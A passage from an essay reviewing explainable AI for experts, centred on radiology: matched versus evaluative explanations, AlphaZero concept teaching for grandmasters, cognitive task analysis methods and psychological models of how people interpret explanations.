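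In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are more pessimistic, doubting that current methods can provide trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. They prefer thorough validation, which means testing the model's accuracy across many patients and settings.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, presents some of the evidence for this position. Medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much. In another experiment, people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula than when they couldn't. That result is also awkward for Rudin, since a model with a visible formula is interpretable. Ghassemi would reserve explanations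 for auditing models and tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it was trained on data from a different population.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still warns that many explanation methods may add uncertainty rather than remove it. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes the danger of reading an explanation as a causal claim about the patient, and familiar vocabulary could make that danger worse. For example, an AI flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the explanation names low blood pressure as the main factor. A clinician may conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure, but the explanation shows at most that the model used the reading.

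Supporters of matching can reply that validation doesn't settle what to do about the patient at hand. A trial may show that a model is right 90% of the time, but the radiologist needs to know whether this X-ray is among the 10% it gets wrong. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit the critics' arguments and still defend explanations.

A hospital could also have auditors study strange-looking heat maps before it adopts a model, and then give radiologists explanations in their own terms. But if the auditors miss the fault with the word "portable", radiologists can't find it from the "patchy opacity" explanation.

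### Helping the expert test the decision

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster and proposes "evaluative AI", which would resemble Prudence. Evaluative AI may narrow down the options, but it doesn't normally recommend one.

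Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, and that the usual explanation then gives them only reasons to accept it. Miller cites Rudolph's (2003) research on trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

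Miller sketches an AI tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour. It lists the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach using a measure called weight of evidence. It compares how probable a piece of evidence $e$ is if a hypothesis $h$ is true with how probable it is if $h$ is false:

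$$w(h:e) = \log_2 \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds.

In an invented example, a patient is short of breath and has a fever, and the X-ray shows haze in both lungs and an enlarged heart. For simplicity, we assume that the cause is either pulmonary edema or pneumonia, and that both were equally likely at the start.

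| Evidence (invented figures) | Share of edema patients | Share of pneumonia patients | Weight for edema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze in both lungs | 80% | 20% | +2 |
| Enlarged heart | 60% | 30% | +1 |
| Fever | 20% | 80% | −2 |

The weights add up to +1, which makes edema twice as likely as pneumonia, or about 67% against 33%. Adding them assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. That is often untrue in medicine, which is one way such a display could mislead.

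A matched explanation and an evaluative display could present the same information as follows.

| | Matched explanation | Evaluative display |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Marks the haze in both lungs and names it | Lists edema and pneumonia as worth considering |
| Case for edema | The haze and the enlarged heart together suggest edema | If the radiologist selects edema: haze (+2) and heart (+1) for, fever (−2) against |
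| Case for pneumonia | The fever makes pneumonia possible | If the radiologist selects pneumonia: fever (+2) for, haze (−2) and heart (−1) against |
| End | Probably edema; compare with an earlier X-ray | No conclusion |

If the patient has edema, the matched explanation leads to the right answer faster. But suppose the patient has pneumonia and a heart that has been enlarged for years. Every finding in the matched explanation is present, so a radiologist who checks them will find nothing to reject. With the evaluative display, a radiologist who knows about the old heart condition can discount the line for the enlarged heart, which brings the total to zero and makes pneumonia as likely as edema. With the matched explanation, comparing the image with an earlier X-ray might also reveal that the enlargement is old, but only after the radiologist has read "probably edema".

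The difference is smaller than the contrast between Bluster and Prudence suggests. Anyone can add up the weights in this display and see which diagnosis the AI rates highest. A version without numbers would hide this better, but the radiologist would have to guess how much each item matters. The AI also selects which diagnoses to list, and a radiologist may never think of one it left out.

Miller is also partly arguing for matching. He relies on research by Klein and colleagues in which experts intuitively pick out a few likely options and then examine them one at a time, a process that evaluative AI is meant to fit. An evaluative display might be the better match for the radiologist in Kaufman and Kirsh's study who started from a hypothesis. Designers can also combine the approaches. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), for example, presents a tool that uses concept-based explanations to show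 evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

In experiments by Le and colleagues, people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. However, they went against the AI when it was right slightly more often than people who saw a recommendation. In the X-ray case, a radiologist who starts out believing the patient has pneumonia could make this mistake if the patient actually has edema.

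Evaluative AI also takes more effort. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, but people may behave differently when they have work to finish. Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which making people think before they saw a recommendation slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked those designs least. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, accepts that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation but considers the extra effort worthwhile when stakes are high and there is time to explore. Miller likewise recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. That excludes much of driving and air traffic control, and perhaps reading a long queue of routine X-rays.

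Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A completed sudoku needs no account of how the solver reached it, because anyone can check the rows and columns. Most decisions are harder to check, and Fok and Weld think this is why explanations have so often failed to make people and AI together more accurate than either alone. They also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation.

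An unfaithful explanation can still help an expert verify the AI's output. If the AI marks a lesion and the radiologist looks there and sees one, what the network responded to matters little for that patient.

Supporters of matching can also use this argument, since a finding is easier to check when the explanation names it and marks its location. But the impression, which interprets the findings, is harder to verify. A radiologist can confirm a ground glass opacity by looking, but the image alone may not show whether infection caused it. Matched explanations should therefore help more with errors about what is in the image than with errors about what it means.

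### Teaching experts the machine's concepts

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with the 37th move of their second game. The move was very strong, but no established idea in Go accounted for it. It would have been hard to give the real reason for the move using only the vocabulary of Go players. Some researchers conclude that experts should learn from such systems.

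Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The researchers extracted concepts from it in three stages.

1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it rejected. For each pair they looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal activations $z$ that scored at least as high at every step $t$ of the preferred line: $v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^-$. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that fitted, they chose the one with the smallest $\|v\|_1$, the sum of its absolute values, which favours simple directions.
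2. They tested whether each concept could be taught. An earlier version of AlphaZero studied positions that illustrated the concept, and the researchers then checked how often it chose the teacher's move in new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
3. They tested for novelty by comparing how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reconstruct each concept. They kept only those that AlphaZero's games reconstructed better, which removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

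Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero chose.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
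|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so in one continuation White could come out ahead by sacrificing the queen, which would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

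The experiment shows that experts can get better at predicting a superhuman system's choices after studying a handful of examples, but it is weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. The study had only four participants and no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may only have prompted players to look for counterintuitive moves, although they think this is less likely with such experienced players. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final test grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else, so they may have understood the idea without trusting it enough to act on it.

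Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. Their premise is that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to match. For example, researchers named one unit in a language model the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name encourages people to assume that the unit measures what they mean by sentiment. A new name would remind them that it probably differs in ways nobody has identified yet.

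A serious objection to matched explanations is that their familiar terms can mislead experts about what a network detected. Suppose part of a network becomes active for most ground glass opacities, so an explanation reports "ground glass". The radiologist will assume that the network detected what radiologists mean by the term, when it may have responded to a texture that usually accompanies ground glass but also appears in some healthy lungs.

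Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any new concept if the description is long enough, but they think this is impractical, like having to describe a house every time instead of using the word. To show that people and models can share new words, they added some to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numerical representations of those words. One new word let users control the length of responses, and another made responses more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, which helped the researchers study its preferences. These demonstrations are modest, and none taught a specialist anything about their own field.

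Supporters of matching can point out that human and machine concepts often overlap. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. Experts also adopt new terms. "Ground glass opacity" was once new, and radiologists could learn other terms if research showed that they were useful. An explanation could then use those terms and still match how experts reason.

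Teaching also serves a different purpose from explaining a decision. It might improve a radiologist's future decisions, but the radiologist still needs an explanation they can use for the current patient. The grandmasters had time to study and could use chess engines to check which moves were good. A radiologist with a patient waiting has neither advantage, and may not learn for months whether a new sign indicated cancer.

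### The cost of matching when the AI is better

Even with time to study, it can be hard to tell whether a machine is using valuable or irrelevant information. To investigate this, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred the images from 720 breast-screening exams to different degrees and compared how the blur affected ten radiologists and five neural networks. If removing fine detail makes a radiologist or network less accurate, that radiologist or network was probably using the detail.

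For masses and other soft tissue lesions, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks perform worse. In a further test with 120 of the exams, radiologists marked the most suspicious areas. Blurring everything outside those areas harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image, so much of the detail they used seemed to lie outside the marked areas. Makino and colleagues regard this detail as spurious. Networks they trained on blurred images from the start distinguished cancers about as well without it.

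The results were less clear for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. Blurring worsened the performance of both radiologists and networks. Mild blur mainly affected the radiologists, but severe blur kept making the networks worse after the radiologists' performance had levelled off. The networks were evidently using some detail that the radiologists were not. Makino and colleagues could not tell whether this detail was spurious or a sign of disease that radiologists don't know about.

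A matched explanation could have described the outline of a mass accurately while the network was responding partly to texture elsewhere in the breast. A faithful heat map might have revealed the texture, but radiologists would not have known how to interpret it. Teaching them to look for it would have been a mistake for soft tissue lesions and possibly a breakthrough for microcalcifications. The networks trained on blurred images suggest that supporters of matching would do better to make the model rely on more of the features that experts use. For soft tissue lesions, this reduced accuracy little or not at all.

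In other cases, requiring the AI to give reasons that experts can recognise and check could lead to substantially more errors. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and an expert working alone is right in 85. Both are right in 83, only the AI in 12, only the expert in 2, and neither in 3. The expert changes their answer only if the AI gives such a reason. If it can do so in 7 of the 12 cases where it alone is right, the expert ends up with 83 + 7 + 2 = 92 correct answers, compared with 95 from following the AI every time.

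If the AI could give a checkable reason in 11 of the 12 cases, the expert would reach 96 and beat the AI. More generally, the number of errors the expert corrects this way must exceed the AI's lead in accuracy, which is 10 here. The real threshold would be higher, because the expert would sometimes abandon a correct answer after reading a plausible but wrong explanation. The wider the gap in accuracy, the more of the AI's knowledge an explanation must convey in expert terms to justify the expert's veto.

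Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging whether reliance on an AI is appropriate. The usual, outcome-graded standard depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. The strategy-graded standard depends on whether following the AI was the better policy given what the person could have known. An expert who accepts advice from the 95% AI without understanding it, and turns out to be wrong, fails the outcome standard but may pass the strategy standard. Passing the strategy standard does little to help a radiologist who has to justify the diagnosis.

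An AI outperforming experts on a test is not enough reason to abandon matching. The test data may come from the same hospitals as the training data, so the AI may score well by relying on spurious signs like the word "portable". The AI may also lack information that the expert has, such as the history of an enlarged heart. Rudin would add that nobody should assume the most accurate model has to be opaque. But if an AI's advantage persisted across many hospitals and experts could not follow its reasons, acting on its decisions only when an explanation in the experts' own terms persuaded them would harm some patients. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks.

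### Where the views disagree about facts

Much of the disagreement depends on four questions that research could answer.

1. Can researchers capture expert reasoning? Matching depends on it, and evaluative AI needs at least a correct account of how experts compare hypotheses. *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* gives a reason for doubt besides the limits of introspection, since differences between readers suggest that radiologists only partly share concepts such as the margin of a mass. If experts can't describe their reasoning accurately, a matched explanation may copy only the way they talk.

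2. Can a matched explanation be faithful? If models can work from experts' features without losing accuracy, most of Rudin's objection disappears. If they can't, designers must choose between a familiar account and a true one. Technical tests of faithfulness bear directly on this. The answer matters less to Fok and Weld, because an expert can sometimes verify an answer without knowing how the model reached it.

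3. Do matched explanations improve decisions? Trials with clinicians can help to answer this, but the result depends on the comparison. A matched explanation might do better than a heat map and still do worse than evidence without a recommendation, or than a well-validated AI whose advice the clinician simply follows. Cases in which the AI is wrong are especially informative, since each of the rival views predicts that a familiar explanation will mislead people there.

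4. Do the benefits transfer to other fields? A field without radiology's standard vocabulary would make matching harder, and one that allows only seconds for a decision would rule out most evaluative displays. Teaching machine concepts may depend on how soon experts find out whether they were right, which takes moments with a chess engine and can take months in cancer screening.

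## How to study the way experts reason

Designers need a record of how experts reason before they can match an explanation to that reasoning, and experts often struggle to provide one. When the psychologist Gary Klein began studying decisions under pressure, the first fire chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," and said he just followed protocol, according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

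Psychologists have developed a family of methods for studying how experts reason, called cognitive task analysis. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) divides the work into three phases. Researchers interview or observe experts, analyse the results, and set out the experts' knowledge in a form other people can use.

### Observation and thinking aloud

The simplest method is to watch experts at work. A researcher notes what they look at, which tools they use, whom they consult and where they depart from official procedures. This shows what experts do under real conditions, but seldom why. An observer might see a radiologist open last year's X-ray before reading today's, without learning what the radiologist was looking for.

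Written procedures leave out some of the rules that experts use. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected pilots to be grounded until after lunch. An observer would only have seen her glance out of the window.

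In a think-aloud study, an expert says what they are thinking while they work on a case. The transcript records their thoughts in order, including ideas they tried and abandoned. Ericsson and Simon, the psychologists who set out the standard theory of the method, distinguished voicing thoughts as they occur from explaining them, because asking for explanations can change how people reason. Kaufman and Kirsh recorded explanations, so a think-aloud study of the same X-rays might have found different reasoning.

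Think-aloud transcripts have gaps too. People recognise familiar things too quickly to describe how, and they often fall silent when a problem gets hard. The method is also impractical in some jobs, since an air traffic controller who is talking to pilots can't also narrate. Transcription is slow as well. Hoffman estimates that an experienced typist needs seven to ten hours for each hour of recording. At that rate, Kaufman and Kirsh's 13 sessions of 90 minutes would have taken about 135 to 195 hours to transcribe. Speech recognition has removed much of that work, but someone still has to interpret the transcripts.

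The cases chosen for a study affect what it finds about how experts reason. Hoffman notes that difficult cases can reveal more than routine ones, citing two experts in aerial photographs who had to do a lot of detective work to interpret a radar image. A designer who studied only such cases might conclude that experts always reason this way, and the resulting explanations could be too laborious for the routine cases that make up most of their work.

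### Recalled incidents and eye movements

Researchers cannot ask a fire commander to think aloud during a fire, so Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method. An expert recalls a real and unusual incident, and the interviewer takes them through it several times. Hoffman gives a short version of the method.

1. The expert describes a recent case from beginning to end, including what they were trying to achieve.
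2. The interviewer arranges the events on a timeline.
3. The expert corrects the timeline and adds whatever is missing.
4. The interviewer asks about each step. What information did the expert use, and where did it come from? How did the case compare with typical ones? If the expert consulted any guidance, how did they know whether to trust it?

The full method usually adds what-if questions, such as what a less experienced person might have done at the same point.

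These interviews produce a list of decisions with the cues and knowledge behind each one, which is closer to what a designer needs than a bare transcript. Hoffman also suggests asking about times when the expert's judgement conflicted with what the equipment indicated, a situation that users of an AI adviser will face. The main weakness is that experts know how the incident ended, so they may remember the cues that turned out to matter and forget the ones that misled them.

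Eye-tracking records where a person looks, for how long and in what order, without relying on their memory or speech. It could reveal, for example, that a radiologist looked back three times at an area that their report never mentions. But researchers can't tell from the recording what the radiologist thought about that area. The radiologist may have seen a nodule and dismissed it, or looked straight at it without noticing it.

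### From a transcript to a design requirement

Researchers analyse a transcript by dividing it into segments and giving each one a code, a label for the kind of thought it expresses. The codes depend on the purpose of the study. Kaufman and Kirsh used codes for the parts of an explanation, such as findings and hedges, while a study of decision making might use codes for forming and testing a hypothesis.

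In an invented example, a radiologist thinks aloud while reading a chest X-ray from a breathless 70-year-old.

| What the radiologist says | Code |
|---|---|
| "Seventy and breathless, so I'm thinking heart failure." | Hypothesis |
| "Heart's a bit big." | Evidence for |
| "But the haze is all on the right." | Evidence against |
| "That's odd for heart failure." | Test of hypothesis |
| "I want to see the last X-ray." | Search for information |
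| "If the haze is new, I'd call it pneumonia." | Alternative |

The radiologist began to doubt the first diagnosis because one finding didn't fit, and needed an earlier image to settle it. If researchers found the same pattern across many radiologists and cases, a designer could require the display to show the strongest finding against any diagnosis the AI proposes and to let the radiologist open the previous X-ray at the same place. A developer can build that and check that it works, whereas an instruction to "explain like a radiologist" is much harder to check.

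Coding involves judgement, so two people often code the same transcript independently. Hoffman reports that researchers typically look for agreement of 85% or more. Suppose the second coder labels "Heart's a bit big" as a plain observation, because the radiologist never said that it supported heart failure. The coders agree on five segments out of six, or 83%. Their disagreement affects whether the display should list the enlarged heart or present it as evidence for heart failure. Hoffman recommends using such disagreements to refine the codes.

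Percentage agreement can be misleading when one code is very common. Suppose there are only two codes, and each coder assigns the common one to 90% of segments at random. They will still agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of segments. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

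With 85% agreement, kappa would be only about 0.17 (0.03/0.18), where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders applied the codes consistently. They could agree completely about a transcript that misrepresents how the radiologist reached the diagnosis.

Suppose the same radiologist later sees the earlier X-ray and tells a colleague, "New haze on the right, probably pneumonia." This explanation leaves out heart failure and the finding that counted against it. A designer who recorded only this explanation would have no reason to write the requirement.

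### Models of expert reasoning

Research on experts has produced several general models of how they reason. The invented radiologist's reasoning fits the hypothesis-testing model, which Wang and colleagues used as their standard of good reasoning for doctors. An explanation that matched this model would present evidence for and against a diagnosis.

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco proposed a different model in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), after interviewing fire commanders about unusual incidents that demanded expertise. In over 80% of the 156 decision points they examined, the commander recognised the situation as typical of a familiar kind and chose the action that usually went with it. They found evidence that the commander had compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of the decision points.

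In recognition-primed decision making, an experienced commander sees a familiar pattern, thinks of an action that suits it, imagines how that action would play out, and goes ahead if it seems likely to work. The model's most critical claim, according to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experienced people can come up with a plausible option first. An explanation that matches this way of deciding would point out what makes the case typical and flag anything that doesn't fit, while a table comparing several options would match it poorly.

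However, the percentages are based on what commanders remembered. A commander who briefly considered an alternative and rejected it might not have remembered doing so, which would make recognition look more common than it was.

Ramoni and colleagues (1992) proposed the select-and-test model of medical diagnosis, which combines several kinds of inference. Kaufman and Kirsh cite it as an account of how radiologists may reach their impressions.

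1. Abstraction: the doctor turns raw observations into findings, for example by recognising a hazy patch as a ground glass opacity.
2. Abduction: the doctor thinks of diagnoses that could account for the findings and decides which to pursue first.
3. Deduction: the doctor works out what else should be true if each diagnosis is correct.
4. Induction: the doctor compares those predictions with the patient's condition and drops the diagnoses that fail. If the results are unsatisfactory, the doctor returns to an earlier stage.

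Kaufman and Kirsh's sequence from region to finding to impression covers roughly the first two stages of the model. To match the whole model, an explanation would also have to report which predictions the AI checked and which diagnoses it ruled out as a result. Many image classifiers don't check predictions or rule out diagnoses in this way, so there may be no such steps to report.

The same expert may use different approaches at different times. A radiologist could recognise a classic pneumonia at once and test hypotheses only when an X-ray is puzzling. Simkute's *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* offers a design framework that fits the features of an explanation to the strategies experts use under different levels of risk and time pressure. This seems more realistic than assigning a single reasoning style to a whole profession.

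### The gap between deciding and explaining

All these models depend to some extent on what experts say about their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often don't know what influenced their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about position, almost all denied that it had affected them.

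Unlike those shoppers, experts have real knowledge to report, but years of practice make much of it automatic, and they then leave steps out without realising it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three experts omitted when they taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared recordings of the lessons with a list of steps that three other surgeons had helped to write.

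| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts then took part in cognitive task analysis interviews. They described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after prompting, so even with careful questioning they did not mention about a third of the steps. The study was very small, and some apparent omissions may reflect real differences in how surgeons operate. Still, the high omission rate for decisions is a concern, because a matched explanation has to describe decisions.

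Experts can also explain their reasoning in a different order from the one in which it happened. Kaufman and Kirsh's participants mostly explained X-rays linearly, but Kaufman and Kirsh acknowledge that the process of discovery may be implicit and non-linear. Their transcripts contain little evidence about that process beyond a few participants' descriptions of it.

Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, tracked people's eyes to compare deciding with explaining. Sixty-two participants, none chosen for expertise, looked at 160 pictures of everyday things such as lemons, sofas and zebras. They first named each object as quickly as they could. Later they saw the pictures again with the correct names, and they typed explanations for someone who had never seen these objects, such as a very young child.

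People looked around the pictures much more widely when explaining than when naming, probably because naming a zebra takes only enough evidence to be sure, while explaining it to a child means finding everything relevant. How widely a person looked in one task barely predicted how widely they looked in the other (the correlation was 0.16, not statistically significant). The experiment probably exaggerates the gap for experts, since a radiologist giving a colleague a second opinion doesn't have to explain basic anatomy. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat an explanation as a record of how someone made a decision.

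Qi and colleagues also found that AI heat maps resembled people's eye movements during explanation more than during naming. So a heat map that closely matches where experts look while explaining could poorly match where they look while deciding.

### What six paediatricians wanted

Experts also differ from one another, and air traffic controllers don't always solve the same conflict the same way twice. In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) investigated what six Dutch paediatricians wanted from explanations. The doctors, who had 18.6 years of experience on average, each read a file about Miriam, an invented 7-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The file included questionnaires from her mother and teacher.

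The researchers listed 20 kinds of information an explanation could contain, such as similar cases or the evidence for a diagnosis. The doctors rated how important most of these would be when explaining Miriam's diagnosis to a colleague or parent. They then rated all 20 for an explanation that a computer system might give them.

All six diagnosed ADHD and gave similar reasons, but their preferences varied. One consistently valued statements about how the diagnosis would change if a symptom were different, giving them a median of 4 out of 5, while another gave them a median of 2. There was more agreement about what the system should provide. Every doctor rated these seven items as important or very important:

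- the patient information that the system used
- the evidence for its diagnosis
- the evidence against it
- other possible diagnoses
- how certain the system was
- what information would make it more certain
- how well it performed on similar cases

They rated these items highly whether or not the system agreed with them. But the physicians in Xie and colleagues' survey said they would be more likely to want reasons when an AI contradicted them.

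Some of the paediatricians didn't think it important to mention evidence against a diagnosis when explaining the diagnosis to others, but all of them wanted the system to show it. They said they valued the system mostly because it would help them to be more critical. An explanation copied from the way these doctors explain their own diagnoses could therefore have left out evidence they all wanted.

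Schoonderwoerd and colleagues then designed 12 displays, which the same doctors rated. The researchers had first defined certainty as the probability that a diagnosis was correct, but they realised people might take 50% for a random guess. They replaced the percentage with a five-point scale in ordinary language, which is closer to the hedges radiologists use. The doctors found a table of the system's past performance most helpful for judging whether to trust it, although one doctor didn't understand the table.

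The study is useful for listing requirements, but it gives little evidence about which ones would improve diagnosis, because the doctors never used a working system and rated most of the requirements as important. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues warn against showing everything at once, because very detailed explanations may lead clinicians to accept the system's advice without careful thought.

### Better records or a more modest claim

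Combining methods can help with these problems. Think-aloud sessions capture abandoned ideas, interviews bring out the knowledge behind a decision, and eye-tracking records places an expert looked at but never mentioned. Studying several experts also helps. Suppose each of three surgeons describes 66% of the steps in an operation. If their omissions were independent, together they would cover $1 - 0.34^3$, or 96%, of the steps. The real figure would probably be lower, because surgeons are likely to leave out the same automatic steps.

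An incomplete record of experts' reasoning can still be valuable. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which training based on cognitive task analysis had a large effect, about 0.87 standard deviations. Experts' recorded knowledge evidently helps people learn, though it may not help an expert judge an AI's advice.

Researchers can also test a record by using it to predict what experts will do. They could write down the strategy a radiologist appears to follow, apply it to new X-rays, and see whether it leads to the same diagnoses and mistakes. Repeated failure would show that the description was wrong, but success wouldn't prove that the radiologist thinks that way, since different strategies can produce the same answers.

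The other response is to copy how experts justify their conclusions, without claiming to copy how they think. A justification gives reasons that the profession accepts and a colleague can check, whether or not those reasons first led the expert to the conclusion. It also leaves out some bad influences. For example, a radiologist may suspect pneumonia partly because the last three patients had it, but would not give that as a reason in a report.

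This makes the design principle more modest. Designers could no longer assume that a matched explanation fits the way a radiologist reads an X-ray, and they would still need to add what experts leave out of their own explanations, such as evidence against the diagnosis. But this is the version Kaufman and Kirsh's study can support, because they recorded radiologists justifying their conclusions.

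### How people reason with an explanation

An explanation may change how experts reason, so studying how they reason without one isn't enough. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) examined how people use explanations that score each piece of information by its importance. They asked 20 university students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions about, for example, the quality of a wine. Each wine had five attributes, such as alcohol content and acidity. Some explanations gave only the size of each attribute's influence, and others also showed which answer the attribute favoured.

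When the scores showed a direction, all the students used the same sensible strategy of roughly adding up the influences on each side. Without a direction, their strategies varied. Some focused on the attributes with the highest scores and tried to remember similar wines. Others guessed the missing directions from experience and added up the scores. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone and ignored the wine's attributes, which is a mistake because the importance of an attribute depends on its value. Some found the scores confusing and stopped using them.

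Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer model of a person learning from examples. The simulated person compares a new case $x$ with each remembered case $x'$ and gives more weight to cases that are similar and recent:

$$S(x,x') = e^{-\alpha d(x,x') + A}, \qquad A = -\lambda \ln(\Delta t)$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the cases, $\alpha$ is how sharply the person distinguishes between them, $\Delta t$ is the time since they saw the old case, and $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. The probability that the person predicts "high quality" is the remembered high-quality wines' share of the total weight. The strategies differ in which attributes or scores the person remembers and compares.

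The researchers then tested the model on 335 online participants. When people had scores without directions, the strategy that best fitted their answers in 22% to 35% of sessions ignored the explanation. The model generally predicted individual answers better than standard machine-learning models did, but for scores with directions, a small neural network did better on a measure that penalises complexity.

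This research gives designers a way to find out whether an explanation fails and why. It is also relevant to heat maps such as Grad-CAM's, which leave out evidence against an answer. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this omission may make the maps harder to interpret.

The results may not carry over to experts. Rawshan and colleagues chose lay people and topics to limit the influence of prior knowledge, but radiologists draw on a great deal of it when they read X-rays. The participants also had to predict the AI's answer, which is different from deciding whether the answer is right. The model is limited to strategies that the researchers included, so it could miss one that only experts use.

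Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, give prior beliefs a central role. They propose that people expect an AI to decide as they would themselves, and that they interpret its heat map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. For an image $x$, a heat map $e$ and a possible answer $c$, the theory follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

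$P(c \mid x)$ is the probability the person gives, before seeing the heat map, to the AI choosing $c$. The more the heat map resembles the one they would have drawn to justify $c$, the higher $p(e \mid c, x)$ is. For example, a radiologist might initially think an AI is four times as likely to report edema as pneumonia. If $p(e \mid c, x)$ is eight times as high for pneumonia as for edema, the odds change from 4 to 1 for edema to 2 to 1 for pneumonia.

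Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 everyday images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. One group outlined the regions they considered important for each possible answer, and others guessed what the AI had decided, with or without a heat map. The theory's predictions correlated strongly (0.86) with the guesses of people who saw the heat maps. If experts interpret explanations the same way, an explanation that matches their reasoning will tend to persuade them that the AI reasoned as they would, even when it did not.

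## Can an explanation in expert terms be true to the model?

Pazzani and colleagues trained two bird networks identically except for the random numbers they started from, and each network came to rely on a different field mark. Training pushes a network to find one reliable way of separating the species, but not to find a second.

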